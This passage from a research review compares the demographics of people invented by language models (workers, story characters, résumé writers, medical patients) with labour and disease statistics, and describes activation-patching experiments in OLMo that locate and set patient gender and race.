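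The slope β determines how fast the output changes from one occupation to the next. If a model matched reality, ten more women per hundred real workers would mean ten more per hundred profiles. The pooled β for women is 13.26. At that slope, moving from the median occupation to one with ten points more women multiplies the odds that a profile is of a woman by e^1.326, or 3.8. The predicted share of women rises from 30% to 62%, and this 32-point rise in place of a ten-point one is stereotype exaggeration. The curve is S-shaped because the share cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The models generate too few female truck drivers, electricians and construction workers, and too many female nurses and childcare workers. All four models exaggerate in this way, though Gemini does so the least.

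The published slope for women is nevertheless only 0.17 above parity (a slope of 1), which van der Linden and colleagues class as small. This number appears to be an average over the whole range of occupations. Women's real share already runs from almost none to almost all, so even a model that made every occupation entirely male or entirely female would get an average slope only slightly above parity. Asian workers' real shares cover a much narrower range, so the same all-or-nothing behaviour produces a much larger slope. Their published slope of 2.10 above parity therefore does not mean that the models stereotype them twelve times as strongly as women.

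The table shows the uniform shift for each model, in percentage points at the median occupation.

| Model | Women | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | −23.7 | −10.9 | +4.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | −44.3 | −10.8 | +6.8 | +12.6 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | −34.6 | −11.1 | +12.5 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | −17.7 | −10.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
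| All four pooled | −6.1 | −32.1 | −10.8 | +9.4 | +3.4 |

A simple average of the differences from the BLS figures across all occupations and models gives somewhat different results. White workers are underrepresented by 31 points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers are overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

The pooled result for women is misleading. Three of the four models raised their share, and the plain averages also show a modest excess of women. Only Gemini lowered it, and only in the robust regression used for the main results, which gives less weight to unusual occupations. In the ordinary regression, Gemini's intercept is −0.52 instead of −0.93, which means about one percentage point too many women. The robust method also gives very small standard errors for a sample of 41 occupations (0.006 for GPT-4's intercept, compared with 0.226 in the ordinary regression).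 By a rough calculation using the larger errors, none of the four shifts for women clearly differs from zero. The evidence for the S-shape is stronger, since the slopes for women are significant in both regressions.

The shift for Black workers is similar across the models, but their median real share is only about 11%, so a shift of −11 points means that the models left them out almost completely and had no room for a larger shift. GPT-4 did write Black security guards and bus drivers. For Asian workers, the average excess of 12 points comes from a few extreme occupations. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points and DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82, yet at the median occupation both models wrote too few Asian workers. The clearest stereotype common to all four models is the Hispanic housekeeper, with the Hispanic share of housekeepers about 48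 points above the real figure. Gemini's profiles were varied overall, but 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic.

Part of the shortage of White workers comes from how workers are categorised. The BLS treats Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so it counts a worker who is both White and Hispanic in both groups. The models could also give several labels but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. About a third of real cooks have two labels, so a model that described cooks perfectly but labelled those who are both White and Hispanic only as Hispanic would appear to leave out many White cooks. The four average gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero, roughly what the loss of double labels would produce. If all 11 points came out of the White share, the real shortage would be about 20 points rather than 31.

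The profiles exaggerated some differences between groups but understated the pay gap between men and women. In the BLS data, men earn more than women in the same occupation, by a median of $7,592 across the 25 occupations with figures for both. The median gap was zero in three of the four models and $750 in Gemini. If the models generally magnified inequalities in the text, they would have widened the pay gap.

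The models also sometimes got the majority gender wrong. Besides the chefs, three of the four made most of their chemists and doctors women, although women are 36% of real chemists and 46% of real doctors. Gemini made 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers women, when the real figures are 20% and 15%.

### More women in the same order

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used a different kind of prompt and found a larger excess of women. They asked for the opening of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given occupation. Ten models each wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, three sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. A program inferred each character's gender from the name, and it agreed with human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that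 the team checked.

Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of a model's characters. They held at least 80% of the roles in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the order with the BLS statistics and with ratings from a 2003 study in which people judged how male or female each occupation seemed.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the proportion of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. For Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.62 with the labour statistics and 0.72 with the human ratings. A tau of 0.72 means about 86% of the pairs were in the same order. All ten models' rankings were closer to the human ratings than to the statistics, although the difference was small for GPT-4o (0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics).

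Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow people's perceptions more closely than the real workforce. Some of the difference may instead come from how the BLS groups occupations. It often combines occupations that the raters judged separately, such as "writer" and "author", so its figures cannot show any difference between them. This alone could make the models' order of occupations look less like the statistics.

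A model can overrepresent women and still rank occupations in a stereotyped order, because the ranking does not depend on the overall share of women. Suppose that women are 10% of mechanics, 40% of lawyers and 80% of librarians, and that a model multiplies the odds of a woman by six in every occupation. Women will then be 40% of its mechanics, 80% of its lawyers and 96% of its librarians. Most characters are now women, and lawyers have gone from mostly male to mostly female, but the order is unchanged and tau is 1. Van der Linden and colleagues call this kind of change a positive shift, and here it is large. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek combined a positive shift with a steep slope, which produces more women overall and sharper contrasts between occupations.

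One would expect this if post-training rewarded female characters in general but left the model's associations with each occupation in place. Chen and colleagues favour this explanation. They compare GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before this kind of post-training became common, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so post-training may not account for the difference.

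Gadhia and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 7B already overrepresented women, relative to BLS figures, in nearly all of 84 occupations. Post-training increased this tendency, even though the fine-tuning examples mentioned most of the 15 occupations in the main experiment more often alongside men.

### Direct answers and film scripts

A model that invents too many women or too many men for a job might be wrong about who does that job. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (September 2026). They asked models who usually performs a role in a certain country. They also asked the same models to write something for a film, podcast, video or image about a person in that role, in a request that didn't mention gender.

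The baseline was a survey of 695 adults recruited through Facebook: 205 in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. They rated 12 occupations and 10 household activities on a five-point scale from "almost always done by men" to "almost always done by women". The small American sample's ratings of the occupations had a correlation of 0.95 with the BLS figures. In India the correlation with official statistics was 0.89 for five formal occupations but only 0.42 for all 12, perhaps because labour surveys miss much of women's informal work.

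The eight models were GPT-5.1, three Llama models, Mistral Small and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. The five general-purpose models' direct answers matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across the 22 roles, these answers corresponded to 44% men, compared with 66% in the models' scripts. The biggest differences were in care and service roles. Cooks, for example, were 16% male in the direct answers and 79% male in the scripts.

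Most of the change occurred in local languages.

| Country and language | Men, asked directly | Men, in scripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |

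The percentages are approximate because Kazemi and colleagues converted them from answers on a five-point scale, treating "most often men" as 75% male. They also counted scripts without an identifiable main character as halfway between male and female. The four English figures for scripts are identical to one decimal place, which would be unlikely if they were separate estimates for four nationalities.

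These results seem to contradict the excess of women that Chen and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Fourteen of the 22 roles in the newer study are household activities, farming or other work outside formal employment, and its prompts specify a nationality. Chen's team determined gender from names alone and excluded gender-neutral names, whereas Kazemi's team used the whole script and kept the unclear cases. The two studies agree better on professional roles. Averaged over all eight models, doctors, engineers and legislators were more often women in the scripts than in the direct answers.

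Lack of information is an unlikely explanation for the skew in the scripts, because the same weights gave an accurate picture of the population when asked about it directly. Film and television also misrepresent the population. Kazemi and colleagues cite studies in which about three in four characters are men. The models' scripts, with an average of 66% men, amplify a bias towards men relative to the survey but are slightly less skewed than film and television. This supports the mirror reading, in which the model imitates the kind of text that the prompt asks for. The study did not examine the models' training data, so the resemblance to films is only suggestive.

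Adding an instruction to the prompt did not bring the scripts into line with the survey. When Kazemi and colleagues told the models to include a balance of genders, or not to default to a man, most models produced too many women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Asking the models to match the real demographics avoided this overshoot but did not reliably improve the match. This is weak evidence against the idea that models merely give typical examples, although each prompt still asked for one script at a time.

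### Younger women and older men

According to census data, men and women in the US workforce do not differ systematically in age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan collected nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr, YouTube and other sources, and found that the women in them were consistently younger than the men. For celebrities, whose birth dates are public, the average difference was 3.3 years on Wikipedia, 5.4 in Google Images and 6.5 on IMDb.

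Guilbeault and colleagues also used nine language models, including GPT-2 Large, BERT and GPT-4, to measure associations in text rather than to generate it. Inside a model, words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists of numbers. The researchers used these lists to place 3,495 social categories on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. "Intern" and "secretary", for example, scored as young and female, and "chairman of the board" as old and male. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two scales was 0.87.

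In June 2024, researchers tested generated text by having ChatGPT (the model GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each prompt included one of 32 names, and the men's and women's names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience. When the prompt gave no name and ChatGPT had to state a gender itself, the age difference was 1.3 years.

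ChatGPT next scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants received higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Both effects were small. Each additional year added about 0.04 points when occupation and name stayed the same, and men gained about 0.04 points more per year than women. Over 30 years, men would gain about 1.2 points on women. Among young applicants, however, ChatGPT scored women above men.

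The workforce as a whole has no age gap between men and women, so any gap in the résumés amplifies bias relative to that baseline. This is less certain for particular occupations, because the census data give ages by gender only for five broad industries. Female cardiologists, for example, might be younger than male ones if many women have entered the field recently, and several of the 54 occupations are similar. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that the chatbot's bias appeared even in sales and service, where women tend to be older than men. The *Nature* article makes this comparison for Google Images, where men appeared older in both industries.

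The study does not show whether ChatGPT amplified the bias in its source text. The 0.87 for GPT-2 Large is a correlation between two scales, so it cannot be compared with the gap of 1.6 years in the résumés. Among the sources, only the pictures have a gap measured in years. The gap for celebrities was two to four times as large as the one in the résumés, so ChatGPT may have weakened the bias it learned, but this comparison is also loose because film stars differ from job applicants. A proper test would need the ages of men and women in the résumés and biographies that the model learned from, and OpenAI does not publish its training data. Guilbeault and colleagues write about "algorithmic amplification", but they mainly show that ChatGPT reproduces a false association and could spread it.

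In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says that the explanation for the bias is probably complex and that writing a résumé offers countless opportunities for stereotypes to enter.

### Which causes the designs can exclude

The four studies varied different things, which determines what each can say about a cause.

| Study | Temperature | Order of the answer | Training text | Post-training |
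| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | Default only | Always name before gender | Not examined | No base models |
| Chen and colleagues | Default only | Free story with a full name | Not examined | GPT-2 XL as the only comparison |
| Kazemi and colleagues | 0.3 for scripts | Free script | Indirect comparison with films | Three locally adapted models |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Several settings | Name given, or gender requested first | Associations, but no ages | Not examined |

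**Sampling settings.** Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their résumé analysis at other temperatures and got the same result, so the default setting of 0.7 did not create the age gap. Temperature may still have contributed to the results of the other studies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a January 2026 study of simulated survey answers, found that at low temperatures two models gave the same answer to some questions almost every time, and that higher temperatures greatly reduced this repetition. In the scripts that Kazemi's team studied, a temperature of 0.3 would turn a 55% chance of a male character into 66%, if the choice depended on a single word.

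Temperature is unlikely to explain all of the concentration that van der Linden and colleagues found. If a model gave men their accurate probability of 64% in an occupation and chose directly between "male" and "female", it would need a temperature of about 0.1 to make 99.5% of the workers men. In such a choice, low temperature also cannot turn a male majority into a female one, which is what happened with chefs and chemists. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, still found links between identity and social role at temperature 1 in 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral, including GPT-5. They measured only how strongly attributes such as gender and occupation went together in 120,000 profiles. Without a labour baseline, their result shows stereotyping but cannot show amplification. Newer and larger models were not consistently less biased.

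The models in van der Linden's audit had to write a name before a gender, and the name usually settled the gender and often the ethnicity as well. This could give a moderate temperature a much larger effect. Suppose a model gives one woman's name a probability of 30% and 70 other names 1% each, half of them women's and half men's. Women then have a total of 65%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks the popular name far more often, and the share of women rises to 96%. If it chose directly between two genders, the share would rise only to 78%. Likewise, a model that tended to call every housekeeper Maria would make nearly all housekeepers both female and Hispanic.

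Van der Linden and colleagues used only one order, so they cannot exclude this. Cao's team also asked for the name first, though their prompt put the occupation after the gender. In the résumé study, the age gap persisted when ChatGPT received no name and had to state a gender, which excludes the 32 chosen names as the cause. The excess of women does not depend on a name field either, since OLMo 3 showed it in free-form stories. The near-uniformity of van der Linden's profiles might still depend on one, and a rerun with gender as the first field would be an easy way to find out. That may no longer be possible with the original models, because developers have retired some of them.

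**Shared training text.** Companies in three countries built the four models in van der Linden's audit, so the patterns they share are unlikely to come from one company's decisions. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the models learned them from similar web text. This is plausible, especially for the Hispanic housekeeper. But developers also use similar methods of post-training, and all four models received the same prompt, so the agreement between the models doesn't show which of these caused the patterns.

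Models also differ in which gender they produce more often when the prompt contains less information. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people from answers to personality tests alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, while two Llama models produced more men. If these models all learned from broadly similar web text, something else must have determined which gender each produced more often.

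**Post-training.** UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model built on Llama 3, was the only one of the eight models in the four-country study whose scripts moved towards women. The shift was 0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2 and narrowly missed statistical significance. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same Llama 3 architecture, moved 0.75 towards men. Developers had fine-tuned UlizaLlama3 on conversations in which most of the users were pregnant women and new mothers, and Kazemi and colleagues see its result as a sign that fine-tuning data can shift a model's output. The comparison is imperfect because the two models worked in different languages, but five of the six models tested in Swahili moved towards men.

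None of the four studies compares a model before and after post-training, so none can show how much of its result post-training caused. All ten post-trained models that Chen's team tested still ranked jobs in much the same order as people do, so post-training has not removed occupational stereotypes. It also does not make models favour women in every setting, because post-trained models wrote mostly about men in Hindi and Yoruba.

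## Invented patients compared with disease statistics

Medical students learn partly from vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients, and teachers can now ask a language model to write as many as they want. Epidemiologists have estimated who gets each disease, so researchers can compare a model's invented patients with real ones, much as van der Linden and colleagues compared invented workers with the real workforce.

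### GPT-4 and 18 conditions

Zack and colleagues searched the medical literature in July 2023 and found no study that had measured GPT-4's biases in clinical use. They chose 18 conditions for their own study. Some, such as COVID-19, affect all groups about equally. Others have known biological links with sex or ancestry. These include multiple sclerosis (MS), in which the immune system damages the nerves, and sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflamed tissue form, usually in the lungs. A few, such as tuberculosis and hepatitis B, have real or perceived links with geography or poverty.

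The researchers used ten prompts to request descriptions of patients with a given condition, including demographic details, in formats ranging from a case report to a one-line summary. They ran each prompt 100 times per condition at a temperature of 0.7. The resulting 1,000 patients per condition gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points from published US figures.

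GPT-4's patients differed significantly from real ones in every condition, except in gender for prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia (a disorder of pregnancy), which each affect one sex. The table uses the US shares that Ahsan and colleagues cite.

| Condition | Group | Share of US patients | Share of GPT-4's patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Women | 66% | 97% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 76% | 96% |
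| Sarcoidosis | Women | 64% | 84% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black patients | 38% | 97% |

Since temperature had little effect, the skew must come from GPT-4's probabilities. These must have differed from real prevalence in a way that depended on the disease. A constant preference for women cannot explain why GPT-4 invented substantially more male than female patients for conditions that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer.

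The same is true of race. In the labour audit, GPT-4 included almost no Black workers in the median occupation, whereas here nearly all its sarcoidosis patients were Black. A general tendency to add or omit Black people is unlikely to explain both results, although the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4. For most diseases GPT-4 wrote too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but for hepatitis B and tuberculosis it wrote too many.

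Zack and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding that the user taught medicine in the United States made little difference. Naming Canada or Norway produced more White patients for most diseases, although Canada's population is more racially diverse than that of the United States. Telling the model to consider how common the disease is in each group had no substantial effect. Telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. Kazemi and colleagues found a similar overshoot when they asked for a balance of genders in film scripts. As with the scripts, the failure of the prevalence instruction is only weak evidence against the typical-example explanation, because each request produced a single patient.

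All of these prompts named a disease and left GPT-4 to invent the patient. In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a diagnosis in 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's gender or race. The rank of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven of the cases. In one, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the remaining patients, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

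Cardiologists had rated the patient from one of the heart cases in an earlier study, which allowed a comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of its answers about a man and 58% of those about a woman, while the cardiologists showed no significant difference. The cardiologists did favour men for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. GPT-4 rated angiography as moderately important for both sexes, averaging slightly higher for men (5.29 against 5.02 out of 10). GPT-4 therefore showed more bias than the cardiologists on the stress test and less on angiography.

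Other researchers have since found skewed demographics among patients invented by other models. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families, which wrote health records for 20 diseases. In the five largest models, the gender mix differed significantly from disease statistics for 17 or 18 of the diseases. The two smallest seemed less biased, mainly because many of their records were unusable. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) reports that Baichuan, a Chinese model, was more likely than Qwen and Ernie to underrepresent ethnic minorities in teaching cases.

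Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to mid-2024 and found that 22 reported some bias. They warn that journals publish negative results less often, so the true proportion may be lower. Seven of the 24 studies dealt inadequately or unclearly with other factors that could have produced the differences.

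### The same test on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice a stereotype. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with OpenAI's o3-mini and the full version of DeepSeek-R1, both released in January 2025. With the same 18 conditions, ten prompts per condition and 100 runs per prompt, the two models produced 36,000 vignettes. This time every prompt specified a US population.

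For each group and condition they calculated

misrepresentation = share of the model's patients − share of real US patients.

If 60% of the HIV patients a model invents are Black and the real share is 40%, misrepresentation is +20 percentage points. Docking and colleagues treated anything beyond 20 points in either direction as significant, and their conclusions held when they moved this threshold to 10 or 30. The table gives the median over the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets. Docking and colleagues derived the GPT-4 figures from the 2024 study.

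| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black patients | +15 | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White patients | – | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic patients | – | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian patients | – | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | – | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |
| Conditions over the threshold, race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
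| Conditions over the threshold, gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A condition exceeds the race threshold if any one of the four groups is off by more than 20 points, so this threshold is easier to exceed than the one for gender. The gender counts also look milder than they are because the 18 conditions include prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, where a model can hardly get the gender wrong. DeepSeek-R1 therefore crossed the gender threshold in 12 of the 16 conditions where it realistically could.

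Both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender was in the majority. The medians for women are negative because more of the conditions on the list affect mainly men. The exaggeration could be extreme even when the majority was slight. Both ranges for women begin at −47, which is possible only if women are at least 47% of the real patients. If they were also the minority in that condition, as the pattern implies, then women made up less than 3% of the patients the model invented for a disease that affects the sexes almost equally.

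The comparison with GPT-4 is less secure. Docking and colleagues did not run GPT-4 again alongside the newer models, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. They argue that the comparison is conservative, because adding a mention of the United States should have brought the newer models closer to US figures. But this addition had barely affected GPT-4, so it probably matters little in either direction. The finding that reasoning models are no better at matching real patients is reasonably safe for race, but for gender, o3-mini did slightly better than GPT-4, by two conditions.

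Even a reliable comparison would not show that reasoning makes the skew worse, because the three models also differ in training data, size and post-training. A better test would compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model but answers without a long chain of reasoning.

### The typical patient and the most common patient

Docking and colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before 20 randomly chosen vignettes out of its 18,000. When the model chose a patient's race or gender, its reasoning mentioned associations between groups and diseases, with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but included no figures. The researchers think this supports the idea that models write typical cases rather than representative samples. They also suggest that reasoning may strengthen a stereotype by mentioning it explicitly. Twenty traces from one model are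 too few to test these ideas, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

The phrase "more prevalent in" suggests how a true statement could lead to a very skewed sample. Suppose a disease is three times as common among members of a group that makes up 13% of the population. The group then accounts for 31% of patients (0.39 out of 0.39 + 0.87). If a model always infers that a patient belongs to the group because the disease is more prevalent there, 100% of the patients it invents will be from that group.

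"Typical" can mean the most common kind of patient or the kind doctors associate with the disease. If it means the most common, the majority in the output should match the real majority. It does for arthritis and MS, where most patients are women, but not for sarcoidosis, where about 38% of US patients are Black, compared with 97% of the patients GPT-4 invented. The sarcoidosis result makes more sense if "typical" means the patient doctors associate with the disease. An exam question is more likely to mention race when it is a clue to the diagnosis, just as web captions are more likely to mention a mechanic's gender when the mechanic is a woman. The models may therefore be reproducing medical teaching material accurately, which would support the mirror reading. Neither team counted the patients in that material, which would be necessary to find out.

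Docking and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the vignettes in pairs. On average, 35% of the distinct words in a pair appeared in both vignettes, and fewer than 0.1% of pairs were near-duplicates. The models varied the text much more than they varied the patient's race and gender, so the skew is not a result of repeating one memorised vignette.

One way to test the typical-case explanation is to show the model the patients it has already written and ask for the next one. Docking and colleagues propose this, as well as explicitly telling the model to follow the epidemiological distribution, but they tried neither. In a Dutch study that Omar and colleagues describe, repeated adjustments to the prompt made GPT-3.5's vignettes more diverse, which gives some reason for optimism.

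### Setting a patient's gender inside OLMo

Both studies examined only the models' inputs and outputs. Ahsan and colleagues looked for the source of the skew inside OLMo-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, by copying internal values from one run into another (activation patching). They published a first version in February 2025 and added three other models in the final version that November.

They began by checking that OLMo had the same problem as GPT-4. Using the same ten prompts, they found that 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its MS patients were women, compared with 64% and 76% in the United States. (Their paper puts GPT-4's figure for women with sarcoidosis at 97%, but Zack and colleagues reported 84%, so OLMo was considerably more one-sided than GPT-4 here.)

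The search then went as follows:

1. The researchers gave OLMo the source prompt "The patient is Male" and stored the MLP's output at the word "Male" in each layer.
2. They asked for a patient with a given disease, told the model to begin with "Gender:", and recorded the probability p that the next word was "Male".
3. They repeated the request, but at one token in one layer they replaced the MLP's output with the stored value from the same layer. They recorded the new probability, p*.
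4. They did this for every combination of token and layer.

For each combination they calculated a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p).

The score is the fraction of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" that the patch achieved. If the patch raises the probability from 5% to 62%, the score is 0.57/0.95 = 0.6. A score of 1 means "Male" has become certain, and a negative score means it has become less likely.

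The score, averaged over six conditions for which OLMo wrote too many women, stood out at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name ("sclerosis" for MS). This location is plausible because earlier research had found that MLP layers add information about a thing to the representation of its name.

The researchers then patched only this position and generated 1,000 vignettes per condition. The patch worked only when they at least doubled the stored value, and then every patient became a man. The rest of the text stayed sensible. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to measure the vignettes' perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. The patched vignettes scored below 4, about the same as the originals, compared with 15.54 after a deliberately faulty patch.

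Ahsan and colleagues do not explain why the patch had to be stronger. A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total rather than replacing earlier layers' contributions. By layer 18 the total may already contain signs that the patient is a woman, and later layers can add more, so a male signal of normal strength may be too weak to outweigh them. Doubling it shows that a strong enough signal at this point determines the gender, but it also puts the network into a state it might never reach by itself.

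A result in the appendix is consistent with this explanation. OLMo made too many of its colon cancer patients male, so the researchers patched in the value from "preeclampsia". The share of women rose from 8% to 96% at the original strength and to 100% when they doubled it. Making patients female was easier than making them male, as one would expect if other parts of the network were already biased towards women. But the two experiments also used different diseases and source prompts.

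The other models needed different layers and different amounts of scaling.

| Model | Layer patched | Condition | Men before | Men after, original strength | Men after, scaled up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 18 of 32 | MS | 6% | Ineffective | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 of 32 | MS | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 16 of 42 | MS | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 39 of 64 | MS | 10% | 96% | 96% |

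In all four models, a patch at one layer could change the gender of most patients, which is good evidence that the signal is concentrated. However, the layer's position varies between models. The first version of the paper located gender in the middle layers, but the best layer to patch in Llama was near the beginning. Gemma had high rewrite scores at two or more layers, and scaling the patch by a factor of up to 20 never made all its patients men.

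### From prostate cancer to nurses

Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether a disease can signal gender as the word "Male" does. They took the value at "prostate" from a request for a patient with prostate cancer and inserted it into requests for patients with sarcoidosis or MS. When they scaled it up, every patient was again a man. The network had evidently inferred the gender from the disease and represented it in a form that worked for other diseases.

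Patching also worked outside medicine. The researchers had OLMo complete sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", combining 17 templates with 28 stereotypically female professions. The model used a female pronoun in 46 of the completions. The researchers used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of five, then patched the value from "prostate" into the other 26. The pronoun became male in 25 of them, and the last one changed at a factor of seven.

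This generality makes the signal useful for controlling gender in a model's output, but less promising as an explanation for the exaggeration. The same signal works for nurses, secretaries and patients with several diseases, whereas the size of the skew varies from case to case. Something specific to each disease must determine how strongly the model's output is skewed towards one gender.

### Race is harder to change

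OLMo also exaggerated racial differences. It made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with a real share of about 38%, and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21%. When Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the patients' race by patching, they found no single best position. Patches had an effect at several tokens, both in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, so they also tried patching a layer together with up to five layers on either side. The table shows how often a hepatitis B patient had the intended race after patching.

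| Intended race | Layer 4 alone, doubled | Layer 4 and neighbours | Layer 19 alone, doubled | Layer 19 and neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 88% | 73% | 32% | 36% |
| White | 48% | 61% | 26% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 99% | 97% | 2% | 97% |
| Average | 78% | 77% | 20% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that information about race is more dispersed than information about gender, because patching several layers worked better than patching one. In OLMo, patching several layers worked better at layer 19 but not at layer 4, where one layer did as well as the whole group. The results for sarcoidosis showed the same pattern. The outcome also depended on the intended race, and White patients were the hardest to produce at layer 4.

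The evidence from other models is clearer. In OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a scaled patch at one layer produced the intended race in 8% of sarcoidosis patients, and a patch across 11 layers did so in 76%. In Gemma, patching three adjacent layers was enough to raise the figure from 24% to 91%, so the information was not very widely spread. Llama was an exception, since a scaled patch at one layer already produced the intended race in 66% of hepatitis B patients.

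### Depression risk

Patching can also assign a gender or race to a patient when the text mentions neither. Ahsan and colleagues used this to test how OLMo judges the risk of depression. They took 1,000 summaries of real hospital stays by women with anxiety, left out any that mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient". They then asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk.

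Hospital summaries mention many conditions, so there was no single disease name to patch. The researchers instead replaced the running total at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, at double strength. When they asked for the patient's gender, the model gave the assigned one about 95% of the time. It gave the assigned race about 78% of the time and never named the opposite group in the remaining cases.

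Averaged over four wordings of the question, OLMo judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often (± 2.2) when the patch made them women than when it made them men. The gap between Black and White patients was 8.25 points (± 5.8). When the researchers wrote the gender or race into the prompt instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. The two methods therefore gave nearly the same gender gap. The race gaps were in the same direction but differed in size, although the margin on the patched result is wide enough to include 4.3.

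Because the summaries were otherwise identical, the experiment shows that the assigned group affected the model's judgement, but not that the model amplified a bias. Doctors also diagnose depression more often in women and, according to research that the paper cites, in Black adults. Without knowing how much doctors' judgements of the same summaries would differ by group, we can't tell whether a gap of 3.5 or 8.25 points is larger than theirs.

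### Where gender is encoded and what exaggerates it

The patching experiments identify a place in the model where a researcher can set a patient's gender, but they do not explain why 98% of OLMo's sarcoidosis patients are women when the real figure is 64%. Even if OLMo had matched the real figure, it would still need some internal signal for gender, and a strong male value at layer 18 would presumably still make every patient male. Since the experiment would probably give the same result with or without amplification, it cannot identify the cause of amplification.

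OLMo-2-32B-Instruct overrepresented women among its invented patients with MS, but not among those with sarcoidosis. For MS, a patch at one layer changed the gender of nearly all the patients. Evidently, a model can represent gender in a way that patches can control and still exaggerate the gender imbalance for only some diseases.

The sampling temperature explains little of the gap. Ahsan and colleagues used 0.7, which would raise an accurate 64% to about 69% if the gender depended on a single word. Most of the exaggeration must therefore come from the training text, how the model learned from it, or post-training.

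To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the skew in the training text and see how the output changes. They could first measure the share of women among sarcoidosis patients in OLMo's public training text, in the base model's output, and in the finished assistant's output. If women already make up 98% of the patients in the text, OLMo has copied the skew, but if they make up about 64% in both the text and the base model's output, post-training has added it.

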